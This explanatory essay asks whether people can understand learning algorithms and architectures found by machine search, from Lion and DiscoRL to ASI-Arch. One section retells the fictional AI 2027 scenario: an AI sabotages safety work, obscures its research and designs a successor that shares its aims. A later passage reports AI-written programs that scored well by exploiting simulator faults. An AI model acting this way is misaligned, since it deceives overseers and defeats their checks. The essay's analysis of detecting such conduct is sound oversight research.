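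The cost of large training runs gives developers a reason to avoid unexplained changes. Piper suggests that pretraining a new leading model may cost a billion dollars. At that price, no developer can try 8,192 versions. Developers have to predict from small runs which changes will still help in a large one, and relying on a change is less risky if somebody understands it. Clune likewise thought that manual design used computing power more efficiently than an AI-generating algorithm would.

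The same pressure appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher each think about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough computing power for their experiments. When labour is plentiful and experiments are scarce, it makes sense to think harder before running each experiment. According to the scenario's appendix, plentiful labour would especially benefit interpretability, which depends more on thought than on computing power. Understanding a network could also reveal large improvements that a search in small steps would miss.

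This is a good reason to expect some theory, at least for changes that go into the largest runs. It is a weaker reason for small experiments, which use so little compute that agents can collect many unexplained gains before anyone starts a large run. Prediction also doesn't require explanation. A curve fitted to ten small runs might correctly forecast a 2% improvement at full scale even if nobody knows what causes it.

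Agents could help to clear the backlog by removing changes from a recipe one at a time, or in pairs, and measuring how much performance is lost, which is tedious work for people. This would use computing power that developers could otherwise put towards finding the next gain.

### Designs that change faster than the tools

Researchers develop interpretability tools for existing networks. Suppose the tools for a new architecture take a year to develop, and the architecture stays in use for three years. People can then study it properly for two of those years. If AI systems replace it after six months, the tools are never ready in time. People could fall permanently behind even if they could understand every design given enough time.

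*DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* predicted that models would learn to reorganise their own architectures and learning algorithms, and that interpretability would fail as a result. In the discussion that followed, the essay's author called this something of a worst case. The author said the difficulty was analysing a system that keeps changing quickly, and thought interpretability was promising if architectures ended up resembling the brain.

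One critic replied that architectures probably won't change that much. Brains vary so little between species that an expert on human brains can easily switch to studying squirrel brains, and artificial networks may also settle into a handful of designs that work well. Many existing tools could also work on new designs. For example, researchers can already train a small program for each of many kinds of network to recognise a topic from the network's internal activity.

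The critic also argued that one part of a network can use another's results only if they arrive in a form it can process, and that the network eventually has to turn them into words. Researchers have used this to study transformers, whose last step turns the model's numbers into scores for the next token. They can apply that step to the numbers halfway through a large model and get a readable hint of what the model is about to write.

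This shortcut works because a transformer's layers use roughly the same format for their numbers. A new architecture might use different formats in different places. Even with a shared format, the intermediate steps in a long chain of reasoning might not correspond to any word. The critic's argument makes it less likely that people would lose all access to the reasoning, but it doesn't show that they could follow it.

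AI systems could also build the tools faster. According to the essay, interpretability could keep up with such rapid change only if people handed the work to AI systems they already trusted. That again raises Lermen's objection that nobody yet knows how to build a trustworthy automated overseer.

### A designer that wants its successor to share its aims

An AI with aims of its own might deliberately make a design hard for people to follow. If it wants its successor to share those aims, it needs to understand how the successor's aims arise, so it has a reason to build one it can inspect. If people would object to those aims, it also has a reason to keep people from understanding the design. The result would be a successor that the AI can understand but people cannot.

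The central problem in the story *AI 2027* is that automated research favours designs people cannot follow. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to develop better ones. In March 2027, these systems find a way to give models latent reasoning, which carries far more information than written words. By September, the internal language of the system Agent-4 is as incomprehensible to its AI overseer as the overseer's own language is to people. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, and the story splits into two endings.

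In the first ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain continues to use Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, with the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 first works out how its own network operates, so Agent-5 is much tidier. *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as something between a neural network and a traditional program, with many of its weights rewritten in "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code". A footnote to a passage on OpenBrain's monitoring system adds that people can still read all the code but can't understand it.

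Agent-4 also misleads people about its research. It claims the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations, because a clear one might help them change its aims. According to another footnote, only some of the work really is too complicated for people.

In the second ending, OpenBrain slows down and researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict each other because they can't coordinate their answers. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability, and that its findings are complicated but not completely beyond human understanding. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but by January 2028 a transparent successor roughly matches what Agent-4 could do the previous October.

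A story can't show how likely any of this is. The argument behind it also holds only if several things are true at once. The AI must have aims that differ from its developers', care whether its successor shares them, and have enough influence over the design to act on this without getting caught. It must also be able to give a successor particular aims, which people can't yet do reliably. An AI that lacked this ability might prefer to delay its replacement. If it developed the ability, people might obtain its methods and use them for their own purposes, as they try to in the second ending.

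### What evidence could confirm or refute

These arguments make different predictions, so evidence could support one and count against another.

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a score produces tangled designs | Parts become more interdependent as a search continues, unless the score rewards simplicity | Long searches still produce parts that people can study separately |
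| AI teams have less need to explain their work | Outside engineers take longer to understand designs that agents produced with less human involvement | Engineers understand them as quickly as human designs that perform equally well |
| Gains accumulate faster than explanations | The separate effects of changes add up to a figure further and further from the total improvement | Most changes help by about the same amount with or without the others |
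| Designs change faster than the tools | New architectures go out of use before anyone has working tools for them | Existing tools work on new architectures with little adaptation |
| An AI designs a successor to share its aims | Isolated copies give conflicting accounts of a design, or conceal parts of it from people | Explanations are consistent and help people to predict what the design will do |

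All of these comparisons must be between systems of similar capability. The claim about tangled designs is the easiest to test, because outsiders can study the algorithms that machine search has already found. Only the laboratories can check whether unexplained gains are accumulating, because they hold the records of what they changed and when.

An AI's intentions are the hardest to test. Agent-4's copies gave themselves away by contradicting each other, but a more careful AI might prepare a consistent story in advance, so consistent explanations are only weak evidence of honesty. Engineers can test an explanation more strictly by using it to predict what will happen when they change part of the design, then making the change. A wrong or deliberately confusing explanation should lead to bad predictions, whatever the AI's reasons for giving it.

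## Can people understand the learning algorithms that machine search has found?

Researchers have published several learning algorithms that machine search found. A learning algorithm is the part of the training procedure that determines how a network's weights change. Some searches produce the algorithm as code, and others produce it as a second neural network. People have explained most of the code, at least after cleaning it up, and one small network. They have explained only parts of a larger network that outperformed many human-designed learning algorithms.

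### Lion, an optimiser found as code

AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, tried to evolve complete machine learning methods from empty programs. On toy problems, it rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) applied a similar search to the optimiser, one component that large models need.

An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. The standard optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which stops weights with large gradients from taking much larger steps than the rest. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

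The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW, written as a list of simple statements. In each round, the software picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered a statement in the copy. The new program then replaced the oldest one. To score a program, the software used it to train a small network, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The search used about 3,000 chip-days. The best of two million random programs was far worse than AdamW, so trying programs at random would not have worked.

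The winning program had 21 statements, and many of them, such as those calculating the square root of 0.627 and the tangent of 1.457, had no effect on the result. Towards the end of a typical search, about 70% of statements were redundant. They did not lower a program's score, and some became useful after a later mutation.

The program looks tangled, as we should expect from a search that optimizes a score, but it was easy to simplify with software that traced which statements the outputs depended on and deleted the others. That method would not have worked on Thompson's evolved circuit, where cells with no connection to the output still affected it.

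| Version | Statements | How it became shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Raw program | 21 | |
| Pruned program | 12 | Software deleted statements that could not affect the outputs |
| Lion | 6 | People simplified the mathematics and removed steps that made no difference in tests |

People did the second round of pruning by hand. Three of the remaining statements squared a number, took the square root, and divided the original number by the result. That always gives 1 or −1, so a single sign function could replace all three. The researchers removed a hyperbolic cosine because the next step overwrote its result without using it. They also removed an arcsine and a limit on the size of the gradients, after finding that training went just as well without them.

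They called the result Lion. For a weight w with gradient g and momentum m, one step is:

1. c = 0.9m + 0.1g
2. new w = w − η(sign(c) + λw)
3. new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

Suppose w is 0.5, m is 0.02, g is −0.1, η is 0.01 and λ is 0.1. The negative gradient means that increasing the weight would reduce the loss on the latest batch of data. But c is 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008, which is positive, so Lion reduces the weight anyway, to 0.5 − 0.01 × 1.05 = 0.4895. The momentum falls to 0.0188. If the latest gradient had been −0.2, c would have been −0.002 and the weight would have risen to 0.5095. Lion uses only the sign of c, so it takes a full step even when c is barely above or below zero.

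### Why Lion works, and what simplifying it changed

A competent reader can follow Lion's three lines but can't tell from them why it trains some networks better than AdamW does. In one test by Chen and colleagues, Lion raised an image-recognition model's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%. On large language datasets, it made little or no difference to the loss. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average instead of two.

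The researchers suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. When trained with Lion instead of AdamW, their image model fitted its training images less closely but recognised new images better. A version of Lion that used the same averaging factor in lines 1 and 3 did worse than AdamW, so using two different factors matters.

The theory came later, and part of it is visible in line 2. If λ is 0.1 and a weight rises above 10, λw is greater than 1 and outweighs the sign, so the weight shrinks whatever its gradient is. Later in 2023, Lizhang Chen, Qiang Liu and others showed mathematically that Lion in effect minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Nobody had specified such a limit in the search. The theory identifies the problem Lion solves but doesn't explain why solving it should help a network recognise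 new images.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that, like Lion's, arrived at updates based on signs, although it kept some of Adam's other terms. That makes it less likely that Lion's main feature was an accident of one search. The new optimiser also gave more weight to recent gradients than Adam does, possibly because each trial lasted only 500 steps. This weighting may reflect the conditions of the search more than anything useful about training.

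Because people can read the rule, they can also repair it. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the sudden jump between −1 and 1 can stop some models from settling on a solution. It describes a variant that replaces the jump with a smooth curve, the arctangent.

The researchers could measure no loss from simplifying the program into Lion, but the simplification changed the algorithm. The raw program updated its momentum in two stages, with factors of about 0.9 and 1.109, whose product is 0.998. Lion uses 0.99 instead. A factor of 0.998 averages over roughly 560 past steps, while 0.99 averages over only 100. The main tests were of Lion, so they show that the simplified rule works well but don't show that it is equivalent to the original.

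Lion is also a favourable example. Chen and colleagues chose it from several discovered programs partly because it was simple. The search started from a human design, and its programming language had no loops or conditions, which the team had tried but found didn't improve the results. A search with fewer restrictions might produce programs that people can't reduce to three lines.

### A learned network that people replaced with a formula

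Some searches adjust the weights of a neural network instead of writing code. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) used this approach to improve reinforcement learning and then worked out what their network was doing.

Researchers call the learner in reinforcement learning an agent and its scores rewards. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action it could take. If one update changes the policy too much, the agent can get worse, so a popular method called PPO limits the change. It uses two numbers:

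- r is an action's new probability divided by its old one.
- A, the advantage, measures how much better the action was than the agent's average.

PPO encourages the agent to choose a good action more often only until r reaches a fixed limit, such as 1.2.

Lu and colleagues replaced this limit with a penalty calculated by a small network with 128 hidden neurons. They used many slightly different versions of the network to train agents to control a simulated robot called Ant, then shifted the network's weights towards the versions whose agents earned the most reward. This took two days on four graphics processors. Agents trained with the resulting network did better than agents trained with PPO on most of the other simulated robots too.

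All eight of the network's inputs came from r and A, so the researchers could plot its behaviour on a flat map, with r along one side and A along the other. For good actions, the encouragement faded gradually instead of stopping at a limit. For bad actions, once the probability had fallen far enough, the network pushed it back up. Agents therefore kept trying actions that had gone badly, and explored more, although nobody had set up the search to reward exploration.

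The researchers then wrote a formula with the same two features. It calculates a penalty f, which training subtracts from r × A:

- If A is zero or positive: f = ReLU((r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2))
- If A is negative: f = ReLU(log(r)A − 0.6 tanh(log(r)A / 0.6))

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For an action with an advantage of 1, the formula leaves 94% of the original incentive when the agent chooses the action 1.5 times as often as before, and 42% when the agent chooses it three times as often. For an action with an advantage of −1, the probability can fall to about 56% of its old value before the formula resists any further fall.

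The formula performed as well as the network on simulated robots. The researchers had left one feature of the map out of the formula, a set of sharp spikes near r = 1, because including it didn't help. They suspected the spikes were a side effect of how they had built the network. So people understood this algorithm well enough to rebuild it as a formula that worked equally well on those tasks.

The researchers had prepared for this before the search began. They gave the network only r and A, partly so that they could analyse it, although they thought that other information, such as how far training had progressed, might help in some applications. They also started the network close to PPO. A version that started from scratch did much worse, even though it used far more computing power. They restricted the search to penalties that are never negative, and that are zero and flat where the policy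 hasn't changed. An existing theorem guarantees that, in an idealised setting, a method with such a penalty never makes the agent worse, so the researchers knew this about the network before they analysed it.

### A learning rule that is still a network

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL gave the search much more freedom. Human-designed methods specify what an agent should predict, such as the reward it can expect after an action. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that also make predictions with no meaning set in advance. A second network, the meta-network, determines how the predictions and the policy should change after each batch of experience. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) calls this network a teacher because it reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and sets targets for the agent to move towards.

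The meta-network starts out random. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own game. The search calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts it accordingly. After the search, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and people can use the network to train new agents on new games.

The search that produced the first version, Disco57, used 57 Atari games. The researchers tested Disco57 on two collections of games it had not been trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search, which produced Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it improved as the search included more games. According to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of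 Experience* (Luo, 2026), finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores.

The researchers could explain part of what they had found. Some of the predictions indicated upcoming large rewards, and others indicated how varied the agent's choices would be. According to Luo, they also analysed how Disco57 builds new predictions from earlier ones. But they had not explained how Disco103 uses its memory, a set of numbers that it carries from one update to the next.

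Luo studied the memory by interfering with it. One experiment used Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling object. With its memory intact, Disco103 trained good agents when Luo scaled the rewards by any factor from 1/1,000 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, Disco103 still worked with large rewards but failed when the rewards were much smaller than normal. So the memory somehow helps Disco103 learn from small rewards.

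Luo then moved memories from one training run to another. In runs with very small rewards, agents scored about 0.9 out of 1 with a memory from a similar run. With a memory from a run whose rewards were a million times larger, they scored 0.53 if the memory could adapt and 0.02 if Luo held it fixed. These results show what the memory does in certain situations, but not how.

The same study shows how easily people can misunderstand a black box. Luo reversed the controls in Catch and compared agents trained with Disco103 to agents trained with DQN, a human-designed method. DQN was learning from a much larger store of old experience, most of it out of date after the change, and the Disco103 agents seemed to recover much better. This made the discovered rule look more adaptable, but when Luo gave both methods stores of the same size, DQN did slightly better.

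Luo's findings may not hold for larger agents, because the experiments relied on small, simple games. When Luo tried the full Atari version of Pong, all 30 runs stayed close to the worst possible score, so there was no successful learning to analyse.

Gaspard used Disco103 to train small agents on six familiar tasks and compared them with agents trained by DQN. Disco103's agents did better on two tasks and worse on four. On Qbert they averaged 874 points and DQN's averaged 409, while on Breakout they averaged 1.6 and DQN's averaged 9.2. These results don't contradict Google DeepMind's, because Gaspard's agents were smaller, had far less training, and read the game's memory instead of seeing the screen. But someone who wants to use Disco103 in a new setting can't tell from its weights whether it will do well, and has to try it.

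Establishing even a basic fact about Disco103's behaviour can take hundreds of experiments, whereas a person can work out on paper that Lion won't keep growing any weight beyond 1/λ. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines how Disco103 behaves when agents learn alongside partners that are also learning. It reports 432 runs to test whether the rule's unusual behaviour came from poorly chosen settings. Better settings hardly changed the results, so the paper attributes the behaviour to the rule itself.

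### Why some networks are hard to turn into formulas

Because the PPO-like network depended on only two numbers and had no memory, people could replace it with a formula. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step for several discovered algorithms. Their software generated artificial inputs, recorded a network's outputs, and searched for a formula that reproduced them.

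This worked for the simplest network but failed badly for one with about 20 inputs, where the software tended to settle on formulas that gave almost the same answer whatever the inputs were. The researchers did not try it on rules with memory. One such rule, an earlier relative of DiscoRL, has 19 inputs at each step, so a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. DiscoRL has even more inputs. In Gaspard's experiments, each agent gave the rule 600 numbers as predictions alone.

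Goldie and colleagues rated the formulas their software found as only moderately readable, because they were full of unexplained constants. They rated neural networks the least readable option but the most scalable, because only networks could make use of many inputs over long periods. If that remains true, developers who want the best learning rule may have to accept one they can't read.

The comparison is limited because the researchers judged readability subjectively and ran each search only once. They also found that formulas rarely performed better than the networks they came from, so developers have little reason to produce them except to understand the algorithm.

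### When a language model writes the algorithm

Language models can search for code with far fewer attempts because they can use the scores of earlier attempts to propose a sensible next one. These searches usually test only tens of programs, whereas each search for Lion tested 20,000 to 30,000.

In 2024, Chris Lu and others used this method to find DiscoPOP, a loss function for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people have marked as better. Let x measure how much more strongly the model favours the better answer than it did before this training, so that x starts at 0. Human-designed losses of this type usually fall steadily as x rises. DiscoPOP blends two familiar curves:

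loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/0.05))

Anyone can calculate this loss, but its shape is odd. It is 0.79 when x is −0.1, 0.85 when x is 0, and 0.87 when x is 0.1, and it falls only after that. At the start of training, it therefore pushes the model slightly towards the worse answer. DiscoPOP nevertheless did well in tests. The formula makes the odd behaviour easy to find, but people still need theory or experiments to find out whether that behaviour helps, harms or makes no difference.

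Goldie and colleagues built on the same system and rated the algorithms it produced as the most readable of those they compared, partly because the language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, explained each proposal in plain words. However, the model wrote these explanations along with the code, before anyone had tested the code. They describe what a change was supposed to do, which may not be why it worked.

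The algorithms were also readable because they resembled existing ones. The language model's best replacements for PPO's penalty were close to PPO's own, and its best optimiser in another test was almost the same as Adam. When the researchers offered the model about 20 inputs, it couldn't use them effectively, and many of its programs produced errors. The model came out in early 2025, and current ones may do much better. If so, their algorithms might differ more from human designs and be harder to read.

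Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines language models with evolutionary search and can rewrite whole files of code. It discovered a short rule for choosing which machine in a data centre should run a job. The rule calculates the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take. It ranks machines higher when both shares are small and nearly equal, so that a machine doesn't run out of one resource while the other sits idle. Google said that the rule recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. It chose this code over a policy learned by a neural network because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

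In this case, Google didn't have to give up performance to get a readable formula. A formula with two inputs was enough to beat the alternative, so we can't infer much from this result about problems where a good solution needs hundreds of inputs.

### The cost of explaining longer programs

Lion and Google's scheduling rule are only a few lines long. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design longer programs for a hardware problem. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. Starting from the best human-designed policy, ArchAgent produced one in 18 days that made simulated processors about 0.9% faster. Previous improvements by people were about as large, but each took several times as long.

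The new policy, Policy31, added four mechanisms. One of them, "Hawks and Doves", counts how often the processor uses each item in the cache and protects the frequently used ones. To measure each mechanism's contribution, the researchers switched them on one at a time. Two provided nearly all the improvement. The other two helped only slightly, and only when everything else was switched on. Interactions like this make improvements accumulate faster than people can explain them.

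Gupta and colleagues had asked the language models for understandable code, but the models sometimes wrote complicated policies anyway. The researchers then changed the search to favour short programs by lowering the scores of long ones and automatically discarding any that exceeded a line limit. This made the policies much easier to explain and reduced the manual testing needed to understand them. People still had to do some of that testing, and the researchers expect it to remain a major bottleneck.

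Search can also make a design simpler. In another experiment, ArchAgent started from the same human policy but designed a cache policy for programs typical of Google's data centres. It removed the human policy's main components and arrived at something close to an older, simpler design. In one set of tests, the new policy was 8.2% faster than a basic method that discards whatever has gone unused the longest, while the human policy was 9.5% slower.

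Readable code is also useful when the score is wrong. One of ArchAgent's early policies appeared to beat the best human design by 3–4%. It skipped the cache when the processor wrote certain data, and because the simulator couldn't handle this properly, the data was lost and the simulated processor ran faster with less to do. A Berkeley team reports a similar case in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers. An AI-written program for sharing work between machines scored well because it was dropping some of the work. Nobody could detect either fault from the score alone, but a person who reads the code might notice the missing data or work.

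Finding an algorithm may now take fewer resources than explaining it. The Berkeley team applied AI search to 11 research problems, and most of the solutions took under 12 hours to find and cost less than $20. By contrast, a full study of Policy31 would test all 16 combinations of its four mechanisms on 19 programs, for a total of 304 simulations. A single simulation can take more than 12 hours, so one processor core might need about five months, although a cluster could run them in parallel.

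### Making explanation part of the search

Since people usually study an algorithm only after the search has ended, one response is to produce explanations along the way. This is the proposal of van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*. They observe that searches led by language models rarely reveal why an algorithm works or which of its parts matter. Their proposed cycle has four steps:

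1. A language model proposes and improves algorithms.
2. Software tests many variants on many problems and estimates how much each component and setting contributed.
3. Other software groups the problems by their structure, such as whether they contain many false peaks where a search could get stuck.
4. The system turns the results into general rules, which guide the language model's next proposals.

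Under this scheme, a developer would get a score and might also learn, for example, that a component helps only on problems with many false peaks. The developer could then predict when that component would be useful. Some of the tools already exist. Van Stein and colleagues describe one, IOHxplainer, which fits a statistical model to the results of many variants to estimate what each part contributes. The search could also stop working on parts that don't matter. Developers therefore have a reason to want explanations even if they care only about performance.

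These explanations would still be incomplete, because a statistical model can attribute 60% of an improvement to one component without showing why that component helps. The method also needs far more test runs than developers could afford with a leading model.

Developers would have to base their explanations on small experiments and hope that they still apply to large ones. In many runs of the search that found Lion, the programs eventually got worse on tasks about 500 times larger than the training tasks, even as they kept improving on the training tasks themselves. An explanation based on small experiments could also fail on large ones.

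## Do architectures found by AI differ from those people design?

Lion and Disco103 change how a network learns, but machine search can also redesign the network itself. Researchers call this neural architecture search, and *Neural Architecture Search by Estimation of Network Structure Distributions* (2019) traces the idea back to the early 1990s. Before language models, people usually listed possible layers and connections, and an algorithm trained many combinations and kept the best. Some of the resulting networks were much smaller than human designs, with up to 800 times fewer weights on one cancer dataset in *Scalable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Neural Architecture Search for Cancer Deep Learning Research* (2019). The list limited how strange a design could be. Most searches also designed a single block and repeated it throughout the network, which saved computing power but favoured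 deep, uniform designs.

Language models can write any layer as code, so they don't need a preset list of layers to choose from. In principle, they could produce designs no person would have thought of.

### ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that used language models, mainly OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, to redesign a network's attention layer. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design made by people. Before storing new information, DeltaNet looks up what its memory already holds in that place and stores only the correction.

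Each round of the search had four steps:

1. **Proposing.** A language model received one of the ten best designs so far, four other good designs, and notes from human papers that seemed relevant to the weaknesses of earlier attempts.
2. **Coding.** The model wrote a new layer and explained the idea behind it. Other models rejected proposals that were too similar to earlier ones or contained errors.
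3. **Testing.** Software trained a small network with the new layer, and a debugging model fixed any crashes. The system discarded networks with a suspiciously low loss, which usually meant that they could see the tokens they were supposed to predict.
4. **Analysing.** A model compared the result with those of closely related designs and recorded what seemed to have helped.

The score had three equal parts: the improvement in loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's mark for qualities such as simplicity, elegance and novelty. Thompson's circuit search, by contrast, had rewarded only performance. The marking scale used human designs as reference points, with DeltaNet at 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human-designed version, at 10.

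ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The team retested about 150 of these at 340 million weights and kept 105, which it called state of the art. It then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours.

The best of the five designs averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks and the weakest averaged 51.11%, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. These improvements are small, and the five designs trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. Some of the 105 designs also share a name and are very similar, so they are not all separate inventions.

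### How familiar the designs look

One of the five finalists, PathGateFusionNet, sends information along several parallel paths. Small components called gates control how much each path contributes for each token. One gate divides the output between a direct copy of the token's information and information from its context. Another divides the context's share between a path for nearby tokens, a path for more distant ones, and DeltaNet's memory.

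Suppose the first gate assigns 30% to copying and 70% to context, and the second divides the context's share 20:30:50. The three context paths then contribute 14%, 21% and 35% of the output. The design also has a path that adds a little unprocessed information, and a final set of gates that adjusts the output.

An expert would recognise nearly all of this. Jordan and Jacobs described gates arranged in levels in 1994, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built gates into their long short-term memory network in 1997. Only the arrangement is new, and the other finalists are variations on it. HierGateNet guarantees important paths a minimum share, while FusionGatedFIRNet, which scored highest, lets all its paths be fully open at once.

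PathGateFusionNet has more parts to study than DeltaNet, but an inspector can also read its gate values. If a gate almost closes a path for a token, that path probably had little influence there. The gate values don't show what information the open paths carry.

Xu, Liu and colleagues asked a language model to identify where the components of every design came from.

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The best 105 |
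|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% |

These figures probably understate the human contribution, because the earlier experiments had drawn on human papers. The best designs mostly used gates and convolutions, a standard way to combine each token with its neighbours. They rarely used exotic components, such as mechanisms inspired by physics.

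The system also drew general rules from the 105 designs and applied them to three other architectures designed by people. Average scores rose by 2.05 percentage points for GLA, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. If the designs had depended on accidental interactions, as Thompson's circuit did, the rules would probably not have helped GLA so much. The two smaller gains are weak evidence, especially since the team reported only a selected variant of each architecture.

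### What other searches found

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports an architecture search with the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and benchmark scores as the ASI-Arch paper, so it doesn't count as independent evidence. It reports that the largest models were trained on 100 billion tokens, whereas the ASI-Arch paper reports 15 billion. The smaller figure is probably right, because the ASI-Arch paper gives 30,000 training steps, each with 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which comes to 15.7 billion tokens.

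ASI-Evolve also searched for reinforcement learning algorithms and ways to clean training data. Its cleaning methods were ordinary written instructions, such as to remove leftover web code and duplicates but keep specialist content. They raised a 3-billion-weight model's average benchmark score from 40.17 to 44.13.

One of the learning algorithms is less original than it sounds. The standard method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The new algorithm compares each answer's reward with that of every other answer in the group, compresses the differences with the tanh function and averages them. Suppose one answer out of four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. Subtracting the average gives 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, while the new method gives 0.76 and −0.25. Whenever answers are marked either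 right or wrong, the two methods divide credit within a group in the same proportions, so any improvement must come from how much weight each group gets or from the algorithm's other changes.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) provides independent evidence from a system called Genesys, which started with five architectures designed by people and a library of 297 papers. One language model proposed changes, another reviewed them, and others wrote the code. Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them, at sizes from 14 million to 350 million weights.

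The best five designs again look familiar. One modifies the transformer's attention, and another combines two Mamba layers with a hierarchy of memories. At the largest model size, on six of nine benchmarks, at least one of the five beat all the human designs, but their best average score was 61.81%, against 61.78% for an ordinary GPT-style transformer. The other four had lower averages than three of the human designs. In a test of 100 proposals, Genesys's programs averaged 181 lines, compared with 220 for the human code in its library.

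A newer study, *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), used much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to improve a language model with about 50 million weights. Each experiment trained the language model for ten minutes. The agents worked on nine separate goals, such as using fewer weights, less training data or less memory, while keeping the model's predictions nearly as good. They made 32 discoveries, many of them close to current human research.

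The agents' designs varied with the goal. When the goal was to use fewer weights, agents got the total down to as few as 13.2 million. One of their ideas was a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times instead of storing separate weights for each step. They also let the network learn how strongly each repetition should affect the result, much as human researchers had recently done. When the goal was to save memory while generating text, one agent cut the memory for each request from about 33,800 kibibytes to 1 kibibyte, which holds only 512 numbers at 16 bits each.

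The looped transformer is an example of a design that is easy to understand but can make a model's reasoning harder to inspect. The agents arrived at it only to reduce the number of weights.

### Committees and peer review

AI can also design the workflow around a model without changing the model. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) asked GPT-4 to write short programs that called the weaker GPT-3.5 several times and combined its answers. The search kept an archive of earlier programs, which started with human ideas such as having models debate each other.

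On a set of visual puzzles, the best workflow found by AI generated five possible solutions, prompted GPT-3.5 to criticise them as an efficiency expert, a readability expert and a "human-like critic", and then revised and combined them. It solved 13.7% of the puzzles, while the best human-designed workflow solved 8.0%. On school mathematics, the best workflow found by AI scored 53.4% and the best human-designed one scored 39.0%.

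*Review: Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, a blog post, calls these patterns "human-shaped" because they resemble code review and editorial boards. It also says it is odd that a readability expert would help, since the puzzles reward only correct answers, and proposes removing the experts one by one to see which matter. As with Lion, people can follow the design without knowing why it works. A workflow with simpler feedback did better with more advanced models, so some of the complexity may only have compensated for GPT-3.5's weaknesses.

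### Designs that come with reasons

Glia is a system built to produce designs that people can understand. It designs the software that runs language models for users, not the models themselves. In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave it the problem of deciding which of several processors should handle each user's request. One agent ran experiments in a simulator and examined the results, while another asked the first agent questions.

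After about ten unsuccessful attempts, the researcher agent stopped trying new rules and studied where the time went. It found that 26% of requests had to start again after a processor ran out of memory. A request with a short prompt of 50 tokens, for example, still needs about 94 more blocks of memory as it generates a 1,500-token answer. The agent proposed keeping some memory free and making new requests wait when too little was left. It combined this with an earlier idea of handling short prompts first, and the average time per request fell from 40 seconds to under 23. The agent took less than two hours and 20 simulations, while a human expert had needed more than two weeks and over 100 simulations to reach similar insights.

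People can also use the explanation to predict when the design will stop helping. If requests are short and memory is plentiful, few will have to restart, so holding requests back has little benefit. Hamadanian and colleagues did find the design less effective in those conditions.

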